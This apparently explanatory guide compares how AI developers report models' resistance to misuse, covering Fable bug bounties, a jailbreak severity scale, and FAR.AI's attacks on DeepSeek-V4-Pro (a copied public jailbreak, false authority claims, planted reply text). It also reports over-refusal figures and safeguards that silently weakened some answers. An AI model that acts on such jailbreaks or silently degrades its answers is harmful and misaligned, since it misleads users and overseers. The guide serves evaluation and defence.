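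These classifiers don't cover cheating in games, stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, or fraud and scams that don't involve malware. Anthropic blocks some of these activities with separate classifiers and doesn't consider others harmful. A strong result for the cyber classifiers therefore doesn't show that Fable resists being used to plan a scam.

### Red-teaming the classifiers

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had internal teams, private companies, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak by the time Anthropic described the results in a statement on access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model.

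The more detailed figures in the Fable 5 card, as reported by SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, come from several separate exercises:

| Exercise | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreaks and two that worked on specific tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs, trying to create ransomware | 20 hours | Unsuccessful |

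The public bug bounty, which paid people for finding weaknesses, averaged 100 attempts an hour. At that rate, many attempts were probably automated or small variations on one another. Both successful jailbreaks involved what Anthropic called "simpler, more dual-use tasks".

Two successes in 100,000 attempts would be a success rate of 0.002%, but that isn't comparable to the 8.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks that succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested Astra without its outside safeguards, whereas the bounty hunters were attacking Fable's safeguards, and their total includes every poor idea anyone tried. A bounty hunter who finds a jailbreak after 500 failures can still use it again.

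The 10a Labs exercise tested Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards around it. The results are evidence about the safeguards, but a more capable model might have produced something more dangerous in response to any requests that got past them. An unnamed outside partner tested the final launch version of Fable 5 and found that it didn't comply with any single-turn requests related to cyberattacks, though single-turn requests are the easiest kind to refuse.

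Some attacks succeeded on simple tasks. Anthropic described the tasks in one set of tests as mostly simple and unlike real cyber use, with some involving little more than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. The Fable 5 card describes the cyber safeguards as very hard but not impossible to break, which fits these results.

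These bounty figures concern cybersecurity and shouldn't be used to judge the biology classifiers. They also date from June, before Anthropic revised the biology safeguards and released two further versions of Fable. Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. This helps when comparing those two models, whose cards both date from September, but the Fable 5 bounty didn't test either of them.

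Testing continued after release. Following a dispute over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, through which researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review.

### Anthropic's scale of jailbreak severity

A count of jailbreaks doesn't show how much damage each one could do. Anthropic began work on a common severity scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. It began this work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to powerful models for defensive security work. Anthropic published an early draft of the scale alongside the list of blocked uses.

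The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it, so a critical jailbreak is far worse than two medium ones, and averaging the levels would make little sense.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
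- **Breadth:** On how many different targets or types of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** Once attackers know the technique, how much effort and skill with AI models do they need to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily can attackers obtain the technique? One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester has kept confidential, scores 0.

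Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to fix it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational, however broad or easy it is.

Capability gain depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws in a program, but only three are real. An attacker who needs an expert to identify those three has gained less than one who receives only the real flaws, so the jailbreak gets a lower score.

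The score also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In one version, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can. In another, a jailbroken present-day model finds it, when every security scanner can already detect it. The capability gain in the second case is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

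### What "no critical jailbreak" means

Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This rules out only known jailbreaks at the top level of the draft scale, so either model could still have several rated high. The number found at each level would be much more informative.

The scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is, not how well a model resists one. Suppose the same jailbreak works on two models. The weaker model produces only what free tools already offer, so its jailbreak is rated informational. The stronger model produces expert-level attacks, so its jailbreak may be rated critical. The weaker model looks better on this scale even if its safeguards failed at the first attempt and the stronger model's held for weeks.

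Confidential testing can also lower the rating. A technique that a hired tester finds and keeps secret scores 0 for discoverability, but the same technique would get the maximum score if someone posted it online. This makes sense for judging immediate danger, since fewer people can use a secret jailbreak. But a leak could make a pre-release finding of no critical jailbreaks out of date, even if the model and its safeguards stayed the same.

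The rating can also fall because other models become able to do what a jailbroken Fable can do, which shrinks the capability gain. A lower rating in a December statement than in a June one could therefore reflect better safeguards or more capable competitors.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed a similar scale. If both companies adopted a common scale, a "high" jailbreak should mean roughly the same thing for each. To judge how hard each company had looked for jailbreaks, readers would still need to know the hours spent, the number of testers and the access they had.

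### Anthropic's measures beside OpenAI's

Few of the two companies' figures can be compared directly. Even when both companies test the same kind of behaviour, they use different prompts and often count different things.

| What the test covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Can a reader compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Harmless response rate across many harm areas | Refusal scores for biology and cybersecurity | Only loosely, because the prompts and rules differ |
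| Longer conversations | Share of conversations handled appropriately throughout | Share of individual messages within policy, in simulated mental-health conversations | No, because the unit differs |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts | No score on OpenAI's prompts | Share of attacks resisted, by subject | No counterpart |
| Adaptive attacks | Automated attacker with up to 400 calls to the model | Resistance over a growing number of attempts | Only loosely, because the attackers differ |
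| Malicious agent tasks | Refusal rate in coding and computer use | Average safety score on cybersecurity tasks | Only loosely |
| Running an influence campaign | Capability of a variant with reduced safety training | No score on Anthropic's test | No counterpart |
| Attacks on the outside safeguards | Hours, bounty attempts and jailbreaks found | Monitor catch rates, GPU-hours and red-team findings | No, because there is no common unit |
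| Severity of jailbreaks | Draft five-level scale | OpenAI's own severity criteria | Not until both publish ratings on one scale |

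## Reading the reports of Google, xAI, Meta and open-weight developers

Google and xAI also publish refusal figures, but in forms that are hard to compare with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the safeguards the developer runs outside the model. For these models, third-party tests may be the main evidence a reader has.

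### Google's changes from one model to the next

Google's cards often give the change in a score since an earlier model, but not the score itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, from July 2026, compares that model with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August, compares that model with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The last column below adds the two changes, which neither card does. Lower is better in every row.

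| Test | July: 3.6 against 3.5 | August: 3.7 against 3.6 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.18 |
| Safety across several languages | −5.45 | −0.48 | −5.93 |
| Safety with images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.09 |

The safety rows presumably count responses that break Google's policies. Most of July's improvement in text safety had disappeared by August. Unjustified refusals, Google's term for over-refusal, rose both times, so someone who read only one card would see only part of the increase.

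The sums are valid only if Google used the same prompts and grader in both months. That isn't a safe assumption, because OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on severe biology requests changed between two cards about two weeks apart. A footnote in Google's August card also names a different baseline from the one in the table.

Without a starting rate, a reader can't tell whether a change is large. A rise of 1.17 percentage points could take a failure rate from 1% to 2.17%, more than doubling it, or from 30% to 31.17%, which few users would notice. Google, which can see the underlying rates, describes the two models as performing similarly.

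Even the unit can be unclear. Google labels the July column as percentage points but puts a percent sign after most of the entries. If a model fails on 10% of prompts, a drop of 5.45 percentage points lowers its failure rate to 4.55%, while a drop of 5.45 percent lowers it only to about 9.5%.

A relative figure can help someone decide whether to move from one Gemini model to the next, since it shows the direction of change on Google's own test. It doesn't help them choose between Gemini and Claude. Even if Gemini's failure rate had fallen by two points and Claude's had risen by one, Claude might still fail far less often.

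Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, has the same problem. It reports a change of +0.10% in text safety relative to Gemini 3 Pro, based on automated tests rather than red-teaming. It refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the test methods and safety policies. The two models therefore did almost equally well on Google's prompts, but the change doesn't show how well either did.

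Outside researchers have tested the older model, Gemini 3 Pro. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave it an average safe rate of 88% on standard benchmarks but 41% under established jailbreak attacks. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that attack success rates against it differed by 55 percentage points between single-turn and multi-turn tests. These results don't necessarily apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the +0.10% change Google reported in automated text safety comes from a different kind of test, and a model can improve on one and not the other. But they do show that such a small change rules out little. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found in July 2026 that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300.

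### The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon

For its newest large model, Google published a separate and much longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Someone comparing resistance to misuse should start with the section on misuse safeguards, which runs for about eight pages from page 55. It begins with what Google calls coverage evaluations, for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next part covers adversarial robustness and explains how Google judges the severity of a jailbreak. Its headings mention cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm, but not radiological or nuclear weapons, so a good robustness result shouldn't be taken to cover those.

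The weapons and cybersecurity chapters before this part are longer and easier to find, but they mainly cover whether Argon has reached Google's critical capability levels, which are thresholds for dangerous ability. Like the biology chapter in Anthropic's Fable 5.2 card, they contain little about how well the safeguards work.

Whether the Argon documents came out on time depends on whose access counts as the release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30. Vetted cyber defenders got it first, in a version that *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) described as free of guardrails. Kavukcuoglu announced general availability on October 13, and Google's index of model cards gives the same date for the card. The public therefore had a card on its first day of access, about two weeks after the announcement.

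Google was slower to publish in 2025. In April, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the model's card had appeared weeks after the model, and that one governance expert called the card "meager". The index can't show such delays, because it lists the date Google last published or updated each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is June 27, more than two months after their article.

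### Grok's low rates

xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted a few days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a last-updated date of August 20. A year later the gap was much shorter. *Notes on Grok 4.5* shows that people were already using that model a few days before the company dated its card, July 14, 2026. The company revised the card on July 20.

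SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives absolute rates, which makes it more useful than a list of changes. However, it reports some results as compliance rates, where lower is better, and others as refusal accuracy, where higher is better. The last column below puts them all in the same form.

| Harmful requests tested | Figure in the card | Share not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Requests combined with jailbreaks | 0.73% compliance | 0.73% |
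| General harmful requests | 1.1% compliance | 1.1% |
| Self-harm conversations | 0.5% compliance | 0.5% |
| Biological weapons | 97.9% refusal accuracy | 2.1% |
| Chemical weapons | 96.7% refusal accuracy | 3.3% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 97.9% refusal accuracy | 2.1% |

Grok 4.5 complied with jailbreaks less often than with harmful requests without them, probably because the two tests use different requests. The general set includes some requests, in six languages, whose harmful intent is well hidden, and a model may answer those because it doesn't recognise the harm. If the jailbreak set consists mostly of obviously harmful requests, those could be easier to refuse even with a jailbreak added.

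The card describes the jailbreaks only in outline. They include recent techniques, single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and attacks placed in either the user's message or the system prompt. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many prompts or jailbreaks it used, or how many times it tried each request. It also doesn't say whether its outside filters were running during this test, though it does say that every safeguard was on for the weapons tests.

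An average over many jailbreaks can hide one that works very well. Suppose SpaceXAI tried 100 jailbreaks, and one worked on 73% of the requests while the other 99 never worked. The average success rate would be 0.73%, but an attacker using the one that worked would succeed nearly three times out of four. So the published rate is compatible with FAR.AI's finding, in the same July test, that Grok 4.5 could also be jailbroken for under $300.

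SpaceXAI also keeps updating its set of jailbreaks, so the jailbreak results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* may come from a different mix of attacks.

HackerBench, an internal set of cybersecurity tasks, is the only misuse test in the Grok 4.5 card that includes competitors. It compares Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each running with its developer's standard safeguards. It measures how often each model refuses benign tasks and how often it complies with harmful ones. But SpaceXAI counts harmful and dual-use requests together, so a developer that deliberately allows some dual-use security work would get a worse compliance rate, even if its model refused every clearly harmful request.

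The previous card on this list, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports violation rates as fractions rather than percentages. The rate was 0.00 for harmful requests without an attack, 0.01 to 0.02 with single-turn jailbreaks in the user's message, and 0.30 (30%) on harmful agent tasks. A reader who missed the difference in format could think 0.30 was lower than Grok 4.5's 0.73%. The Grok 4.5 card has no general score for harmful agent tasks, so the two cards don't show whether xAI fixed the weakness.

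Grok 4.7 has since come out with a model card that covers its safeguards, according to *Introducing Grok 4.7* by Cursor, a coding-tool company that works with SpaceXAI on training the models. The card is worth reading for anyone choosing a model now, but FAR.AI's July result is for Grok 4.5, and the test needs repeating before anyone applies the result to Grok 4.7.

### Meta and tests of dangerous abilities

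Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of the arguments in such documents, mentions the report and proposes a test that suits any long report. An outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to the safety claim based on it, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. For example, if a developer wrote that its safeguards had greatly reduced the risk of biological misuse, the reader would look for the attack success rate supporting that claim, and then for the attacks used to measure it. If a step is missing, the reader has to rely on the developer's judgement at that point.

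A report can also contain many pages of testing without covering resistance to misuse. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a November table of published tests from eight developers, includes Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek's R1. The table covers tests of dangerous abilities, so a developer could have a full entry and no published jailbreak results, or the reverse. The July edition lists "None" for R1 on biology and chemistry because no such tests had been published, so the entry doesn't show what R1 would refuse.

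### When there is no figure

A missing figure isn't in itself evidence that a model is weak, because the developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and kept the result private. Although developers have more reason to publish good results than bad ones, a developer that publishes almost nothing about misuse for any of its models will omit figures for the robust ones too. Scoring missing figures as zero would therefore compare how much developers publish rather than how well their models resist misuse.

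When a developer doesn't publish a figure, outside tests are the only evidence, so their design matters more than it would if they were a check on the developer's own numbers. People also tend to use findings on older models in place of the missing figure. *Limitations & Safety* (2026), an unofficial summary of the technical report for DeepSeek V4, appeared three days after the model's release in April 2026. The limitations it highlights from DeepSeek's report concern the model's complicated architecture and the stability of its training. On jailbreaks, it had no independent results for V4 yet, so it discussed earlier models, citing a test by Cisco in which every attack on R1 succeeded. That result is a reason to test V4, but it doesn't show how often attacks on V4 succeed.

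### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on May 11, a little over two weeks after the model's release. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API to send it harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every request when they asked directly. They then tried three kinds of attack, none of which required advanced knowledge of machine learning.

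| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker had to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already public for the previous model | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim of authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Text planted in the model's reply | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of these and part of the reply |

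Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across subjects. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so complying with the attackers didn't make its answers much worse.

The first attack matters most for judging ordinary misuse. Someone had shared it on social media for use on DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. It also worked on every subject, which makes it a universal jailbreak. The other two attacks need controls that developers have through the API but chat app users normally don't.

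A published refusal rate from DeepSeek might not have helped readers. FAR.AI found that V4-Pro refused 100% of direct requests, but a copied prompt was enough to defeat the model. If DeepSeek had published the same result for direct requests, a reader might have ranked V4-Pro above Grok 4.5, which had a 1.1% compliance rate.

FAR.AI doesn't say how many requests it sent, how many tries each one got, or who or what judged the answers. One failed attack among 250 requests, divided equally among five subjects, would produce both the 99.6% overall success rate and the 98% rate for the lowest subject, but so would other combinations. These omissions matter less than usual because the results are so extreme. Even if the grader had counted twice as many successes as it should have, about half the attacks would still have worked.

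FAR.AI says "low-skill" attackers could carry out these attacks, but the people who did so break AI systems for a living, and what took them 45 minutes could take a beginner much longer. Skill matters little for the first attack, which consists of finding a prompt and copying it.

The test also covered only one model, so it can't show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro resists misuse better or worse than Kimi or Qwen. The version tested was the one on DeepSeek's API in May. DeepSeek can change that version but can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, which raise separate questions about how to test open-weight models.

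### Why other tests of the same model disagree

Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran several models through public benchmarks and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, but FAR.AI's attacks failed at most 2% of the time on any subject. Both results can be right because Ubicloud used attack methods from JailbreakBench, a published collection, and FAR.AI used the three described above. A model that scores high against the first set of attacks can evidently still be vulnerable to the second.

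Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 100 on Ubicloud's jailbreak test, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. It also scored 98.12 on refusing harmful requests, compared with DeepSeek's 84.42. These are good results, but DeepSeek scored 93.5 on the jailbreak test even though a copied prompt could defeat it. Kimi's 100 is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who looked for methods outside the benchmark. Ma and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with Qwen3-VL, whose safe rate fell from 80% on standard benchmarks to 33% under attack.

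Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that a later version of DeepSeek's model, V4-Pro-0813, refused none of 840 cybersecurity tasks. The tasks come from CyberGym, which asks a model to work on real vulnerabilities in real code, as a legitimate security researcher might. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict FAR.AI's finding that the earlier version blocked every direct request about cyberattacks. Fireworks AI hosts the model for paying customers and presents the lack of refusals as an advantage. Its result shows that the model will do dual-use security work without a jailbreak, but does not show whether the jailbreak from May still works on the new version.

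## Establishing which version of the product was tested

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's September system card. Yet *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol in July and found none that worked reliably. Both results can be right because OpenAI attacked the model alone, while FAR.AI attacked the product that customers use. Readers can't tell from the model's name which of these a figure describes.

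### Finding the test conditions

The first thing to look for is which safeguards were running. Testers describe this in several ways:

| Wording in the document | What the tester attacked |
|---|---|
| "Helpful-only" or "railfree" | A variant with no outside safeguards and few or no trained refusals |
| "Without system-level safeguards" | The model alone, with its trained refusals |
| "Safeguarded configuration" or "production safeguards" | The model with its classifiers and monitors |
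| "First-party endpoint" | The developer's own API, normally with the safeguards customers get |
| "Checkpoint" or "launch candidate" | A version from before release, which may differ from the final one |

When a document doesn't mention safeguards, it helps to know who ran the test. Developers can switch off their classifiers and often do. Outsiders using ordinary accounts can't, so their tests of a hosted model normally include the classifiers. Testers with special access are the exception. SecureBio, for example, received several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for a version that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate", which suggests that SecureBio relied on OpenAI for that information.

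A result for one model in a family may not apply to the others, even if they share a system card. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 safeguards as layered, "with exact configurations varying across models".

The interface can also affect which attacks are possible and which monitoring applies. FAR.AI's collection includes techniques that rewrite the system prompt or invent earlier turns of the conversation, which users of a consumer app normally can't do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a system that checks whether the model is acting outside its instructions, but not in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces it offers developers. OpenAI's misuse monitors, however, cover all conversations.

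The access tier also affects results. Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion of proof-of-concept exploits from 5% to 90%, about as much difference as it made to Astra. Individual members who haven't turned on an extra account-security setting get ordinary access instead, so even a tester enrolled in the programme should say which tier was active.

OpenAI may also tighten the limits on an account during a test if it considers the account higher risk. An outsider who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account could therefore get more refusals at the end than at the beginning, even if the model has not changed. These access tiers have no common vocabulary, and RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has proposed harmonising the terms for outside testers' access.

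Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, can also affect the result. Timm and colleagues explain that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because it has more chance to notice the trick. They ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest level available, but screened GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 at medium, planning to retest any promising jailbreak at high. The two models that resisted best were therefore screened at a less favourable setting. OpenAI doesn't give a reasoning level for its static jailbreak table.

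The last detail is the snapshot, the particular trained version behind the model's name. In August, for example, ChatGPT and Codex used different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why both GPT-5.6 Sol results can be true

OpenAI, FAR.AI and SecureBio have between them produced at least four biology results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Tester | Outside safeguards | What the tester sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
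| OpenAI | Off | Severe biology requests | 94.3% safe responses |
| OpenAI | Off | High-risk biology jailbreaks | 5.8% resisted |
| FAR.AI | On | Combinations of known jailbreak techniques | No universal jailbreak found |
| SecureBio | On | Requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse | 66.2% refused |

FAR.AI sent its attacks through OpenAI's API during the week of July 13. It used ordinary chat messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and gave the model no agent tools. Timm and colleagues say they were measuring the provider's defences as well as the model's safety training.

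In its account of the path to Astra, OpenAI says it significantly strengthened GPT-5.6's system-level safeguards, then invested further in the model itself with Astra. For the September test, OpenAI switched off the safeguards outside the model, which were the layer it had improved most in GPT-5.6.

About 94 of every 100 high-risk biology jailbreaks got past the model. In a separate test, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology examples. If it flagged the same share of the answers to these jailbreaks, then by a rough estimate about 5 of the 94 would still get through. The true number could be much higher if the same jailbreaks also evade the monitoring.

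The two tests also had different standards for success. OpenAI counted each attack separately, but FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal only if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. A jailbreak that got the model to produce harmful answers to 94% of requests would fall below 75% if the classifiers blocked just over a fifth of those answers. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have given some harmful answers in FAR.AI's test and still have "held".

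The attacks also differed. OpenAI used attacks aimed at earlier GPT models, whereas FAR.AI adapted public techniques without tuning them to any one model. The two may have tested different snapshots as well, since FAR.AI ran its test before the August update.

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in SecureBio's test with its safeguards on than in OpenAI's test without them. This is surprising because classifiers can block an answer but can't make the model more willing to give one. The most likely explanation is that SecureBio chose different requests and wanted the model to refuse some that OpenAI allows.

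A company that buys ordinary API access should give more weight to FAR.AI's result than to the 5.8%, since its users would face similar safeguards. A company that has trusted access with looser blocks relies more on the model's own refusals, so the 5.8% should concern it.

A regulator needs both results. FAR.AI's result is evidence of what someone using public techniques could get from the product in July. OpenAI's figure indicates what protection would remain if the classifiers failed or someone stole the model's parameters. An attacker could infer from the two results that copied techniques are unlikely to work against the product, but that the model itself offers little protection once someone gets past the classifiers.

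### When a different model answers

A tester who sends a request to Fable 5 may get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, because flagged requests can be switched to that model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but that flagged requests sent through the API are refused unless the customer has turned on the fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

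Fallback is rare in ordinary use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. But misuse tests consist largely of the requests that trigger it. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Benchmarking organisations handled these cases differently. Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable came second on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with 93.18% when Opus's answers were included, but came 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate pass rates of 22.8% for tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6%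 for tasks diverted to Opus.

These tests measure ability, so a refusal lowers the score, whereas it improves the score in a misuse test. The choice of method matters just as much in a misuse test. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and the classifiers flag 80. Fable answers the other 20 and gives harmful help on 2. If the fallback is on, Opus answers the 80 flagged requests and gives harmful help on 4.

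| What the tester counts | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| API without fallback, with flagged requests as refusals | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| Product with fallback | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Only the requests Fable answered | 2 of 20 | 10% |

The 2% figure applies to customers who use the API without the fallback, and the 6% figure applies to people who use the app. The 10% figure measures how Fable handles requests that its classifiers miss, so it is more useful for judging the model than either product. The choice of version probably made little difference in FAR.AI's test, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 either.

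Some changes are harder to detect than a switch of model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that users were not meant to notice. When someone asked for help building frontier AI models, these safeguards could rewrite the prompt or adjust the model itself to make the answer less useful. Interconnects reports that Anthropic replaced them with a classifier on June 11, two days after launch. Before then, anyone testing Fable 5 on such requests would have had no obvious way to tell whether an answer had been deliberately weakened.

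### Ranking open-weight models beside protected products

Testers often run open-weight models without classifiers, because an attacker could do the same. The safety index introduced on December 1 in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. *Toward a safer future* explains that the test simulates how "a motivated actor could engage with each model".

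There is a good case for ranking open-weight and closed models together on this basis. An attacker looking for dangerous help can choose any available model, and won't add a filter to one they have downloaded. F5 (2026), a security company, also ranks both kinds on one leaderboard, and reported in August that the capability gap between them was narrowing but the security gap was not. A ranking that left out open-weight models, or assumed they had filters, would miss what that attacker could use.

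The objection to such a ranking is that it compares a model alone with a whole product. A model may rank low only because its developer published the parameters, not because the developer trained it badly. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted very few of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks without its classifiers, so it would presumably rank much lower if testers could remove them. An open-weight model that a hospital runs behind its own filters is also better protected than the ranking implies.

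Artificial Analysis partly answers this objection with a separate index for open-weight models. Cisco's leaderboard instead tests every model in its base configuration with no added guardrails, according to the technology blogger pinishv. Closed models may still have more protection, because an outsider usually can't remove the classifiers that a developer runs behind its own API.

The joint ranking is a fair way to judge what an attacker can obtain, though it may make the open-weight models look more resistant to misuse than they are. Timm and colleagues point out that someone who has the parameters can interfere directly with how the model produces its answer. A test that only sends prompts won't capture this. The joint ranking is a poor guide for choosing a model to deploy behind one's own filters, and a comparison among open-weight models is more useful.

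### Putting a date on each figure

Developers can change a model's safeguards at any time without renaming the model. Fable 5's safeguards changed repeatedly in its first weeks. Anthropic released the model on June 9 and changed its AI-research safeguards on June 11. On June 12 the US government moved to restrict it over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and it became available to users again on July 1, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

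Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that sends requests for finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits to Opus 4.8. According to F5, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique that led to the restrictions in more than 99% of tests, though it also flags some legitimate coding. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so its result reflects the new classifier, unlike the bug-bounty results in the June card. Neither set of results reflects the changes Anthropic made to the biology filters about two months after the launch.

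Safeguards can also become looser. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it planned to expand access through Daybreak and introduce "less restrictive safeguards in the coming weeks". A cybersecurity refusal rate from launch day might therefore overstate how often Astra refused such requests a month later.

The relevant date is that of the test, which can be well before publication. FAR.AI announced its results on July 29 but tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29. A useful note of its GPT-5.6 Sol result would read: "OpenAI's API, outside safeguards on, first screening at medium reasoning, week of July 13, 2026, no universal jailbreak found."

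## Checking the attacks and the number of attempts

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it described the model as about as hard to jailbreak as its recent predecessors. In September it reported that Sol had resisted only 5.8% of high-risk biology jailbreaks. The model had barely changed since July, but OpenAI was testing it with different attacks.

### The same model in two system cards

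OpenAI ran some of the same tests for the GPT-5.6 card and the GPT-6 Astra card, so a reader can check whether Sol got worse over the summer. All these results are for the model without its outside safeguards.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests (1 is safest) | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Dual-use biology requests (1 is safest) | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Cybersecurity requests from real use (1 is safest) | 0.981 | 0.983 |
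| Synthetic cybersecurity requests (1 is safest) | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Adaptive jailbreaks | Similar to recent predecessors | Worse than Astra |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts, high-risk biology | Not included | 5.8% resisted |

Sol handled undisguised requests as safely in September as in July. The 5.8% comes from a test that wasn't in the July card.

The July description was also relative, so it could fit a model that resisted 90% of attacks or one that resisted 10%. OpenAI gave the values only in a chart. The September table shows that resistance was low on the new prompts, with GPT-5.5 Thinking resisting only 11.5% of the same biology attacks. In its August update, OpenAI again found Sol comparable to earlier models against adaptive attackers. Both times, it called the results "directional rather than definitive" and expected the comparisons to change as it improved the test.

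The 5.8% reflects a real weakness, which Sol presumably had in July too. But it is a poor measure of how far Sol is behind Astra, because the attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models.

### How the choice of prompts favours the newer model

An extreme example shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Suppose a tester writes 10,000 attack prompts and tries them on an old model and a new one. The two are equally robust. Each fails on 1,000 prompts, and whether one model fails on a prompt has no bearing on whether the other does. The tester then keeps only the prompts that broke one of the models.

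| Prompts the tester keeps | Old model resists | New model resists |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 1,000 that broke the old model | 0% | 90% |
| The 1,000 that broke the new model | 90% | 0% |

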